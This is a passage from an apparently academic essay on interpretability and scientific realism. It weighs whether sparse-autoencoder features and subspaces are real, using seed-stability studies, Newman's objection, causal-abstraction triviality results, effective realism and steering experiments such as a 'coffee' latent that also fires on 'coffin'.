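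Curves can also make latents look more stable than they are. Suppose two dictionaries each cover a circle with n evenly spaced latents, starting from arbitrary points. Each latent is at most 180°/n from one in the other dictionary. With four latents, that is 45°, which has a cosine of about 0.71, so all the latents would match at a cutoff of 0.7 even if nothing in the network favoured those positions. Some of the stable features in GPT-2 could match for this reason. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher cutoff lowers the stable share, but this would happen with any loosely matched features, so it does not show how many of the stable features lie on curves.

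### Dictionaries made of blocks

If concepts occupy small subspaces, researchers can make subspaces the units of the dictionary. In 2026 Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced block-sparse dictionaries, in which each unit is a block of several perpendicular directions. The dictionary keeps the k blocks that contribute most to an activation. An active block can use any mixture of its directions, so a whole circle can fit into one block.

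In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested this design on artificial data with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. They measured how well the best-matching unit reproduced each feature, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Blocks scored 0.77 on average and single SAE latents scored 0.36. The comparison favours blocks, because a single direction can't reproduce a circle. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65, or 0.59 when the features tended to occur together.

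Across ten block dictionaries that differed only in their training seed, straight lines, spheres, helices and tori (ring-shaped surfaces) almost always ended up in a single block. Other shapes did so in some runs but split across two blocks in others. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none was impossible to capture that way. Providing exactly 128 blocks for the 128 features did not stop the splitting. A new rule that made overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%.

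Subspaces can therefore be as hard to identify as directions. Two runs may find the same total space for a shape but divide it into different blocks. The researcher also chooses the block size, and when blocks were three-dimensional, a single block sometimes contained up to three unrelated straight features. A structural realist who says that subspaces are real must still say which ones, and the answer can depend on the seed and the settings.

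The ten-seed test used only artificial data. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained block dictionaries on two vision models and found that most features were spread over several blocks, but they did not report a comparison of seeds for those models.

### When the data fix individual directions

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs will find nearly the same directions and latent values, apart from order and sign, if four conditions hold:

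1. **Low error.** Both SAEs reconstruct practically every activation closely.
2. **Distinct latents.** Take the latents that are active on either of two inputs. For any list of values z for these latents, (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖², where D is the dictionary and δ is small.
3. **Varied combinations.** Any latent can be the only one that two inputs share. For any two latents, there are also pairs of inputs that have one each and no active latents in common.
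4. **Varied strengths.** Within each combination, the latent values vary freely over some range.

The three axes are too few to meet the third condition in full, but they show why varied combinations help. Suppose only two axes are active on each input, in every combination and at varying strengths. The activations then fill three planes, and any two of these planes meet in an axis, so the planes determine the axes. Most of these activations would need all three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃. If all three axes were active on every input, the activations would not fall into such planes, and sparsity would not favour either dictionary.

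The second condition matters because even a fixed dictionary can leave the latent values open. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions for script and register, a and r, and also their mixture u = (a + r)/√2. Then

2a + r = a + √2u

Both sides give the same activation with two active latents, but the latents differ. The second condition rules this out because a + r − √2u = 0, so ‖Dz‖² = 0 for a nonzero z.

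Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to a TopK SAE to try to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative latent values, penalized latents that are too similar to others active with them, and used an encoder that refines its output in five steps. The table gives the average similarity of paired directions across seeds and the overlap between the sets of latents that two runs activate on the same input. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement.

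| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data that are sparse sums, the full design is almost perfectly stable. On Pythia it is slightly less stable than the plain TopK SAE, and results on the vision model DINOv2 are also mixed. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties. A structural realist could reply that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of a fixed list of directions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the first condition was far from met on Pythia, where the full design's reconstruction error was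 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data.

Stability alone is also too easy to achieve to show that an SAE has found the network's own units. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, make dictionaries more stable by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of data points. They were developed for vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text. Restricting the directions in this way can make runs agree without bringing them closer to the network's own units. Researchers could even get perfect agreement by always using the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, which casts doubt on an earlier report that its features match across layers.

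### Weighing subspaces against individual features

The evidence does not support replacing all features with subspaces. Around half of the directions in the main GPT-2 experiment recurred in almost every training run, and they accounted for most of the features' effect on prediction. Structural realists can accept these directions as lines in activation space, but then they have little left to disagree about with naive realists. The case for larger subspaces is strongest for curved concepts and for the unstable features, which were a small minority in that experiment and had little effect on prediction.

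Individual directions can also recur when the training data changes. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different kinds of text and found that between 26% and 59% of features matched from one kind to another. For principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, the figure was usually 0% and never above 15%. If the data determined only a large subspace, there would be little reason to expect so many SAE directions to recur. These experiments did not vary the seed.

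Their prediction that dictionaries recover common features first offers naive realists another explanation of unstable features, since different runs might recover the same common features but different rare ones. That fits the low frequency of unstable features in GPT-2. It also suggests that larger dictionaries should have a smaller share of unstable features, but the evidence is mixed. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share at layer 7 fell from 8% to 5% in GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M.

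Most of these results come from small models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters, and the ten-seed test of blocks used no language model. Llama 3 8B, the largest language model in the seed comparisons, had the lowest agreement that Paulo and Belrose reported, but its dictionary was also much larger than Pythia's. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same dictionary sizes for each model and found that at most 4% of features were unstable in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller share than in most of their GPT-2 dictionaries. So it is unclear whether individual features become more or less reproducible as models grow.

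## The Newman objection to purely structural claims

Recurring distances and subspaces support structural realism only if claims about them could have turned out false. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued that a claim about structure alone could hardly ever turn out false. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's view, in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), that people know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions.

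### Newman's argument against Russell

Two systems have the same structure if someone can pair off their members so that related members of one are matched with related members of the other. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. A map with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances has the same structure as the group, though dots are nothing like people. If four people each know exactly two of the others, their map is a ring.

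His argument has six steps:

1. According to Russell, people know the structure of the unperceived world and nothing else about it. In particular, they do not know which relation has that structure.
2. Their knowledge must therefore take the form "there is some relation R under which the world has structure W".
3. By Russell's own definition, any set of pairs (or longer lists) of things counts as a relation.
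4. Any collection with the right number of members has structure W under some relation.
5. The claim that some such relation exists therefore conveys nothing about the world except how many things it contains.
6. People know more about the world than that, so Russell's view is false.

The fourth step has a short proof. Take a map with structure W and any collection with as many members as the map has dots. Pair each dot a with a different member, r(a). Then define R by the rule

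R holds between r(a) and r(b) exactly when a line joins a and b.

The collection now has structure W under R. The proof uses only the number of members, so it works for people, planets and activations.

Newman considered whether Russell could exclude "fictitious" relations, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. He imagined four events and used their known structure to name them a, α, β and γ. A relation defined only by listing the pairs that link a to each of the others is fictitious. But the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links the same pairs and isn't fictitious. Russell could exclude it only as unimportant, but nobody can compare the importance of relations when they know only which things each one links.

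Newman concluded that people must know at least one relation directly, such as the relation between adjacent members of a causal chain. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) reports that Russell soon wrote to Newman admitting he had been wrong to say that only structure is known. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2017) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter's text, so how much Russell conceded is open to dispute.

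### Four seasons in a ring

Suppose a researcher records a network's activation vectors for "winter", "spring", "summer" and "autumn" and reports that the network encodes the seasons in a ring. If the report means only that some relation links the four vectors in calendar order, it is true of any four vectors, including random ones, because a list of the four linked pairs is itself such a relation.

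The report becomes testable once the researcher names the relation. Suppose each vector must be closer, in Euclidean distance, to both its neighbours in the ring than to the vector opposite. Four vectors at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a line fail this test whatever their order around the ring, because the vector at 3 would have to be opposite both the vector at 0 and the vector at 1.

With only four vectors, however, the test is weak. The vectors pass as being in calendar order if the two longest of their six distances are winter to summer and spring to autumn. There are 15 ways to choose two distances from six, so if every order of the distances were equally likely, vectors unrelated to the calendar would pass one time in 15. Rings with more members are less likely to pass by chance.

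Even a perfect result does not determine which vector represents which season. Suppose the four vectors are the corners of a square. Of the 24 ways to assign the seasons to the corners, 8 keep calendar neighbours next to each other. Winter can go at any corner and spring at either corner beside it, which settles the other two. All eight fit the distances equally well, so identifying the winter corner requires relations to inputs or outputs, as locating Monday in the circle of days does.

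### Similarity without mechanism

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works like linear CKA but compares tables of distances between responses, often a network's and a brain's. Because researchers specify the distance measure in advance, a close match is not trivial in Newman's sense, but it reveals little about how either system uses its responses.

Suppose three networks all have these activations at one layer:

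| Season | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | −1 |
| Autumn | −1 | −1 |
| Winter | −1 | 1 |

If the seasons begin at the solstices and equinoxes, the first number is positive when day is longer than night, and the second is positive while the days are getting longer. One network's next layer uses only the first number and outputs whether day is longer than night. Another's uses only the second and outputs whether the days are getting longer. The third's uses neither and always gives the same output. RSA finds a perfect match among the three networks, although they compute different things. Reversing the sign of the first number distinguishes the first network from the other two, because only its output changes.

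RSA also leaves open what the activations are about. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a 2021 experiment by Abdou and colleagues, who compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people and found a modest but statistically significant match. Three explanations fit the same table of distances: the models may represent colours, the match may be a coincidence, or the activations may mirror something else that itself mirrors the colours. Patterns in how people write about colours are one candidate, since these models learned from text alone.

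### Matching any algorithm to a network

A structural realist could respond by adding causal relations to the structure, so that it includes the effects of edits as well as distances. Researchers who use causal abstraction do something similar when they test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues did with logic gates.

Researchers look for the algorithm's variables with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites each activation in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable. They then perform the same interchange, but copy the variable's coordinates instead of a neuron's activation from one run into another, and convert the result back. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's, with 100% being a perfect match.

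Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, usually rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** Someone could in principle list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
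- **No lost information.** Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room.** The network can hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- **Success.** The network gives the right answer on every input.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable would have on that input and store it in one coordinate, while the spare coordinates keep the rest of the information. When a swap creates a new combination of coordinates, the map converts it into some activation that produces the required output. Like Newman's proof, this one defines the correspondence case by case to give the desired result. The map has to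 predict the effects of edits as well as link the right things, which was all Newman's relation had to do. Adding causal relations therefore does not avoid triviality if researchers may redescribe the activations however they like.

The experiments show that computers can often find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must determine whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. With linear maps, the match to an algorithm that computes both equalities became much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the algorithm's variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested a difference between layers. Even a network with random weights reached a match of over 80%.

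The exception was an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector and then computes the answer directly. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small, because the information seems to be present in the activations. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them. The alignment was perfect for models of every size when their weights were random. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network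 can do the task.

Linear maps gave more plausible results. For the model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify concluding that the model encodes the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also add something the model lacks.

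Some independent evidence supports restricting the maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers then knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. However, researchers who search only with linear maps would not find such a variable.

Testing a structural claim on new data also helps, because a claim that has to hold for unfamiliar inputs is much harder to satisfy by construction. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps had low accuracy on sentences whose names had not appeared in training. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so they had not memorised sentences, but they did depend on the particular names.

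### Natural relations

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties and relations are more natural than others. Kleiner explains in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* that, applied to Newman's problem, this means arbitrary relations exist but only natural ones count when people describe the structure of the world. In the seasons example, distance would count, but an arbitrary list of pairs would not. The claim that the vectors form a ring under some natural relation could then be false.

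Kleiner reports the objections that scientists' views about what is natural may change and that people may need non-structural knowledge to tell natural relations from the rest. Activations raise a further difficulty because Euclidean distance and cosine similarity both seem natural but can give different results about which vectors are closest. The choice between them depends on which transformations count as mere redescription, and the concept of naturalness doesn't determine which ones do.

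This reply makes structural claims informative, but they are no longer purely structural. Two relations can have the same structure even if only one is natural, so naturalness can't be part of the structure. David Chalmers, who accepts this solution, concludes that any attempt to construct the world from structure needs something beyond logic at its base.

### Relations that the network exploits

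Williams holds that we should treat a structural correspondence as a representation only if the system exploits it. Structural correspondences are everywhere, so the existence of one is little evidence of representation. The correspondence must also help explain why the system succeeds at some task.

His main example is place cells in rat brains. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other. In some models of route planning, the brain searches this network of cells for a short path to a goal. If the connections matched the layout of the places less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

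The same test works for the seasons. Suppose a network computes the next season by rotating the activation a quarter turn around the square and choosing the nearest corner. Moving spring's corner close to summer's should then cause mistakes. Another network might have the same square but look up the answer in a stored list of four pairs. If the moved activation still matched the right entry in the list, distorting the square would cause no mistakes. Only the first network exploits the ring, although RSA would give the same result for both.

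This is the most useful reply for features because researchers can carry out the test. The result is not purely structural in Russell's sense, since it identifies a particular causal process and a task at which the network succeeds. Structural realists who count causal relations as structure, such as James Ladyman, can still accept it, but they must describe the process in terms of the network's own operations. If they allowed any redescription of the activations, the claim would again be too easy to satisfy, as the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows.

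Newman wrote that once people reply this way and admit that they know one relation directly, someone may ask why they can't know other non-structural things too. A naive realist can raise the same objection about features, because a structural realist who takes into account what later layers respond to may already be committed to particular directions.

### Properties that vary with the relation

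Kleiner tries to make structural claims informative without naming any relation. On the traditional understanding, a structure belongs to the world if its elements are real and the specified relation between them exists. The second condition is always met, because a relation is only a set of pairs. Kleiner therefore also requires a real property that survives every change that preserves the relation and disappears under every change that breaks it. In his own field, conscious experience, this property might be the felt similarity of two shades of red.

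In the square of seasons, neighbouring corners are 2 apart and opposite corners are 2√2, or about 2.83, apart. Spring and summer are next to each other in the calendar. Replacing them with summer and autumn preserves that relation and keeps the distance at 2, while replacing them with spring and autumn breaks it and raises the distance to 2.83. Two seasons are therefore 2 apart exactly when they are next to each other in the calendar.

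A ring in the wrong order might run from spring to summer, winter, autumn and back to spring. Two of its neighbours, spring and summer, are 2 apart, but summer and winter are also neighbours and are 2.83 apart. "Being 2 apart" therefore doesn't determine which seasons are neighbours in this ring, and someone defending the ring would have to find another property that does.

The obvious candidate is "being one of the four pairs in this ring", which corresponds perfectly to the ring. Kleiner must deny that this is a real property, and he acknowledges that his solution may belong with those that separate real relations from fictitious ones. His solution improves on simply appealing to real relations because it requires the property to behave as the relation does when things change, which experimenters can test.

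Whether the result is purely structural depends on whether we mean the claim as stated or what makes it true. Kleiner's condition requires only that some suitable property exists, so we can state the claim without naming that property. But the claim is true because of a property of the world, not just a pattern.

Kleiner's account excludes some relations from structural claims. These relations are so irregular that no change preserves them except leaving everything where it is, and Kleiner proves that no property of the required kind can exist for them. The distances among real activations are rarely as regular as those in a square, so a researcher might have to use a coarser relation, such as "closer than average", to apply the account.

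### Votsis on discovering a structure

Votsis concedes that saying only that some relation has a given structure is uninformative, but he holds that structural realists say more than this. In his view, they claim that investigation has picked out one structure among the many that set theory allows, and that the system under study has that structure.

He compares this with counting. Anyone can work out by arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two piles of 133 and 123 objects and finds 256 altogether has learned something about the objects. Similarly, mathematicians can construct any structure they like on a collection, but only observation reveals which structure the observed relations have. Scientists then infer that the unobserved causes of what they see have the same structure.

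This explains why the seasons report can be informative. A researcher who measures the distances between the vectors and finds that the vectors form a square has learned something that could have been otherwise. But the finding is informative because it concerns distance in particular. If the researcher reports only that some relation arranges the vectors in a ring, Newman's proof applies to the report, even though the report is based on measurements.

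Votsis would reply that observation still picked out the relation behind the report. For unobserved things, this depends on Russell's assumption that similar effects have similar causes, which Votsis himself calls questionable. Researchers with a network's weights don't need the assumption because they can measure the activations directly. Someone who sees only the outputs needs it, and it may fail because a network could reach the same answer to two questions by different internal routes. The conclusion about the hidden activations would then be purely structural in content but rest on reasons that are not purely structural.

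Votsis also argues that nobody can specify more than structure. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he holds that any attempt to say which relation a theory is about relies on a background language, and that the same question arises about how to interpret that language. He may be right about language in general, but this gives no reason to treat a list of pairs as equal to a measured distance, because people who share a language can tell the two apart by testing new activations.

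### Reading a neuron's class from its relations

The square doesn't determine which corner is winter, but a less regular arrangement might. Lässig (2025) tested this in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, using networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and asked whether the relations among them are enough to tell which digit each one stands for.

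The relations were cosine similarities between the neurons' incoming weights. Lässig averaged the similarity tables from five networks in which he knew which neuron stood for which digit, and used the average as a reference. For each of ten other networks, he tried all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the digits to the neurons and chose the one whose table came closest to the reference.

| Training | Neurons identified correctly |
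|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 12% |
| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout | 100% |

Guessing would give 10%. Dropout means switching off randomly chosen neurons during training, here 20% of those in the hidden layers. It made almost no difference to how well the networks recognised digits. The method also worked well when the reference came from networks with a different number or size of hidden layers.

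Lässig then repeated the matching with fewer output neurons from the dropout networks. With two neurons, accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Two neurons have only one similarity between them, and swapping the neurons leaves it unchanged. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as he added neurons. A separate decoder, which Lässig trained on hundreds of networks, also did much worse when it received only one neuron's similarities to the others instead of the whole table.

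These results show that a set of real neurons need not have the symmetry of the square. Its pattern of similarities can be irregular enough to rule out every assignment but one. This helps structural realists who want relations to distinguish one feature from another, but it is awkward for Kleiner's account, which excludes arrangements that no reshuffling preserves.

The experiments do not answer Newman's objection, because Lässig chose cosine similarity in advance. If any relation were allowed, each of the 3,628,800 assignments would match the reference perfectly under some relation. The experiments also do not show that relations alone give a neuron its meaning, because the digit labels came from the five reference networks. If someone swapped the labels 3 and 8 in all five, the method would be just as consistent but would label every 3 neuron an 8.

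Lässig considers the objection that his decoder is an outside interpreter. He replies that the decoder discovers structure instead of imposing it, since the same pattern recurs in networks that were not used to build it. This recurrence is a good reason to think the pattern is real, but the neuron's response to images of 3s, not the recurrence, connects the pattern to the digit 3.

The networks with standard training recognise digits about as well as the dropout networks, and their output neurons do the same jobs, yet the matching identified only 38% of those neurons. If a neuron's place among the other output neurons determined what it stands for, most of these neurons would seem to stand for no definite digit, even though the networks use them to name digits correctly. A structural realist can avoid this conclusion by also counting the neurons' relations to images and answers, but researchers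 identify those relations by running the network, not by their form alone.

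## Effective realism and the range in which a feature holds

A claim about features can be tested if it specifies a relation, such as distance or the effect of an edit, but it may hold only for some inputs and edit sizes. Effective realists include these limits in the claim. They think a description can be true within a stated range without being fundamental, an idea they take from physics.

### Theories that mark their own limits

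An effective theory is accurate at one scale, indicates roughly where it will fail, and depends very little on what happens at finer scales. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, builds one from Newton's law of gravity. According to that law, a body at distance r from a mass m accelerates towards it at Gm/r², where G is a constant. To get the effective version, physicists add every correction that the symmetries of the law allow:

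acceleration = (Gm/r²)(1 + c₁(r₀/r) + c₂(r₀/r)² + …)

Here r₀ is a length, which physicists measure along with the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. General relativity later explained r₀ as the radius below which the mass would be a black hole, which is about 3 km for the Sun. The Earth is 150 million km from the Sun, so r₀/r is about one fifty-millionth. If the coefficients are around 1, the first correction is about that size and the second is far smaller. But when r is close to r₀, all the corrections matter equally. If every coefficient is exactly 1, the sum in brackets is 1/(1 − r₀/r), which is 1.11 at ten times r₀, 2 at twice r₀ and infinite at r₀.

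Rivat says that such a theory has intrinsic limits, because its equations show, before anyone takes measurements there, where it will probably fail. Newton's original law has only extrinsic limits, which people discover when a prediction goes wrong. Writing "only for large r" next to the original law would not turn it into an effective theory in this sense.

The corrections can also represent undiscovered physics. They hardly matter at large distances, so a new theory of short distances should change little there.

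### What effective realists believe

The philosopher Porter Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, defends realism about quantum field theories, which physicists use to describe particles. We expect these theories to fail at very short distances, so Williams thinks it is wrong to ask, as philosophers often do, what the world would be like if such a theory were true at every scale. He recommends believing in whatever is robust, meaning that people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. In the early twentieth century, for example, Jean Perrin used several different experiments to calculate the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The results agreed, and he concluded that molecules are real.

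Robustness also helps identify artefacts. Physicists often calculate on a grid of points instead of in continuous space and time. If they put a single kind of electron-like particle on a four-dimensional grid in the simplest way, the equations describe sixteen kinds. Better methods confine the fifteen extra kinds to terms that shrink with the grid spacing. The extra kinds also vary with the method, while the original particle stays the same, so Williams sees no reason to believe the extra kinds are real. By the same reasoning, a latent that appears at some sparsity settings but not others is probably an artefact of the dictionary.

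For Williams, something can be real without being fundamental. Quarks cannot move more than about 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, so physicists need protons and neutrons to explain what happens over longer distances, even though protons and neutrons are made of quarks. Similarly, a feature could be real even though the network's weights and activations determine everything about it.

James Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, explains why a theory's fine detail matters little at large scales. Renormalisation removes detail from a theory in steps. Physicists average over the shortest distances, adjust the remaining parameters to keep the large-scale predictions the same, and repeat. As they do this, theories that started out very different become nearly identical. In Fraser's example, a theory can contain infinitely many kinds of interaction, but only two parameters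 matter at large scales.

Ruetsche gives a simple approximation for how quickly the others fade. Let Λ be the energy of an experiment and Λ₀ the much higher energy at which the theory fails. The strength of an interaction is multiplied by

(Λ/Λ₀)^(d − 4)

where d is a number that depends on the kind of interaction. If d is 6 and Λ is a thousandth of Λ₀, the factor is one millionth. Fraser concludes that we can trust a theory's large-scale claims in advance, because they should survive whatever physicists discover at higher energies.

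Effective realism can also help when several theories fit the evidence. In *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, Ladyman and Lorenzetti cite a version that Fraser and Vickers developed for ordinary quantum mechanics, which is meant to be compatible with all the main realist interpretations. An effective realist about features could likewise believe what rival dictionaries agree on within a tested range, without choosing one of them.

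Rivat accepts much of this but adds that we should believe in an object only if we can specify its defining properties within the range where the theory works. This restriction causes trouble for realists because a continuous field has a value at every point, however close together the points are, so even a very successful field theory does not justify belief in one. The restriction also affects features, because a direction extends indefinitely, through strengths that the network never produces and at which nobody has reason to expect the feature's usual effects. An effective realist should therefore believe only in a limited stretch of the direction.

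### Ruetsche's objection

Laura Ruetsche argues in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) that this strategy makes sceptical doubts "retreat a level" rather than removing them. As Fraser explains her worry, renormalisation shows only that large-scale claims survive changes of theory within the space of theories on which the procedure acts. A future theory of quantum gravity may lie outside that space, so the claims may not survive if the right theory is one physicists have not considered.

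Ruetsche questions the explanation itself in a later paper, *A Problem of Scale*. Physicists remove the units from each interaction's strength by multiplying it by a power of Λ. She points out that a fixed energy such as Λ₀ would remove the units just as well, and the fading would then no longer appear in the simple approximation. The choice seems to be for convenience, so she doubts that it can explain why the theories that describe our world have such a special mathematical form. Her objection does less damage to effective realism, because Rivat also describes how much each term contributes to predictions, and those contributions shrink at low energies however physicists write the strengths.

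Her first objection applies more directly to features. A feature that recurs across random seeds, dictionary sizes and kinds of text is robust across the SAEs and texts that researchers tried. A different method or an unusual text could still give a different result.

### The regime of a feature

A regime is the range of conditions under which a description of a feature holds. A researcher defines a regime by specifying the inputs, the size of the edits, the level of detail and the error they will tolerate. For the Arabic latent, the inputs might be ordinary web pages, and the edits might be additions along its direction up to some maximum length. The level of detail might be the script but not the dialect, and the tolerated error might be 10% of the predicted change in the model's output.

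A feature can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, it may work on every kind of text but only for small edits, or allow large edits but only in English. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which a linear probe predicted a property accurately but steering along the probe's direction had unreliable effects. They also point out that if an edit makes a model refuse harmful requests in an experiment, this supports a claim about the tested conditions but does not show that the edit will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

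### A bound on the size of an edit

For edit size, researchers can estimate the limit from the network itself. Let v be a feature's direction, with length 1, and suppose someone adds av to an activation, where the number a is the size of the edit. Choose one output to measure, such as the network's score for a particular next word. For small edits, the change in that output is approximately

a(g·v) + ½a²(v·Hv)

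The vector g contains the output's slopes, or how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. The matrix H describes how those slopes change.

A linear description of the feature predicts a change of a(g·v), so that doubling the edit doubles the effect. The second term is its error. For this to be at most a fraction e of the predicted change,

½a²|v·Hv| ≤ e|a||g·v|

and dividing both sides by ½|a||v·Hv| gives

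|a| ≤ 2e|g·v| / |v·Hv|

Suppose g·v = 2, v·Hv = 0.8 and the tolerated error e is 0.1, or 10%. The limit is then 2 × 0.1 × 2 / 0.8 = 0.5. At a = 0.5, the linear description predicts a change of 1, while the formula with both terms gives 1.1. At a = 2, the error is 40%.

If the two-term formula still held for large edits, subtracting more of the feature would lower the output only until a = −2.5. The output would then rise, returning to its original value at a = −5, where the linear description predicts a fall of 10.

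The bound is only approximate because the formula leaves out how the curvature changes. Suppose the third derivative of the output along v is never larger than 1.2 in size. The omitted part is then at most 1.2|a|³/6, and to guarantee an error of no more than 10% we need

0.4|a| + 0.2a² ≤ 0.2

which lowers the limit from 0.5 to about 0.41. The formula also fails for networks made of straight pieces joined at corners, such as those whose neurons set negative values to zero. On each piece v·Hv is 0, so the bound allows edits of any size, but the linear description can fail as soon as an edit crosses a corner.

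Both g and H depend on the activation, so the limit varies across inputs. A researcher who wants one limit for a whole regime has to use the smallest or accept that the description will fail on some inputs. Even so, this is the closest that features come to Rivat's intrinsic limits, because a researcher can calculate where the linear description should fail before making a large edit.

### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

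Researchers discover most of the other limits by testing. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had described each latent based on texts that activated the latent.

Some latents behaved as described. One in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. The researchers then used it to steer the model, setting the strength with a coefficient, where 0 changes nothing and negative values suppress the feature. At a coefficient of 2, the model's answer to "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee.

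A latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it with a coefficient of −20 and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent seems to respond to the token "coff" whatever the topic. Another latent, supposedly for Morocco, also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

An effective realist could say that "coffee" is a good description for texts without coffins, just as Newton's law is good for weak gravity. Within that range, the description predicts when the latent is active. But no one could have told from the description or the examples behind it that it would fail on coffins, so the limit is extrinsic. The description "the token 'coff'" also covers both coffee and coffins, which suggests that the researchers had mislabeled the feature rather than found the edge of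 its range.

A latent's activation can depend more on context than on topic. A latent described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone and active mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". The descriptions also drew finer distinctions than the latents' activations supported. Layer 18 had five latents with different coffee-related descriptions, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each. After they adjusted for the latents' different scales, only two of the five lists activated their intended latent most strongly.

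### Steering that is too weak or too strong

The useful range of edits can have a lower limit as well as an upper one. Ronge and colleagues steered a model with a tennis latent and prompted it with "My favorite sport is". Without steering, the model completed the sentence with baseball. With a coefficient of 1 it completed it with soccer and did not mention tennis, and with a coefficient of 2 it wrote about tennis and then other sports.

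This is compatible with a linear description of the scores. Suppose "baseball" starts 3 points ahead of "tennis", each unit of steering adds 2 points to "tennis", and the model always writes the word with the highest score. After one unit, "tennis" is still a point behind, and after two it is a point ahead. "Soccer" could win in between if steering raises its score too. The scores would change in proportion to the steering while the text changed abruptly, so the regime depends on whether the researcher measures the scores or the text.

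The same coefficient also has different effects on different features. The coffee latent worked at a coefficient of 2, while one for sadness needed 10 and one for hypothetical statements needed 15. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the model's behaviour chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

Strong steering can damage a model. In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested 29 features in another model and found that steering with coefficients from −5 to 5 did not significantly reduce its score on a broad test of knowledge. Steering a feature with no effect would also leave the score unchanged. Ronge and colleagues object that the result shows only that the model still works, not that the features do what their descriptions suggest.

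Ronge and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, not as a representative sample, so the cases do not show how often features fail. But they are enough to refute any general claim that a latent's description shows where the latent can be relied on.

A dictionary's training data also limits it. For example, SAEs trained on general text lack good refusal latents. Researchers can therefore treat text unlike the training data as outside a dictionary's regime until they have tested the dictionary on it. This is only a rule of caution, because the Arabic, German or Japanese text that a latent handles correctly may be as rare in the training data as the text it gets wrong.

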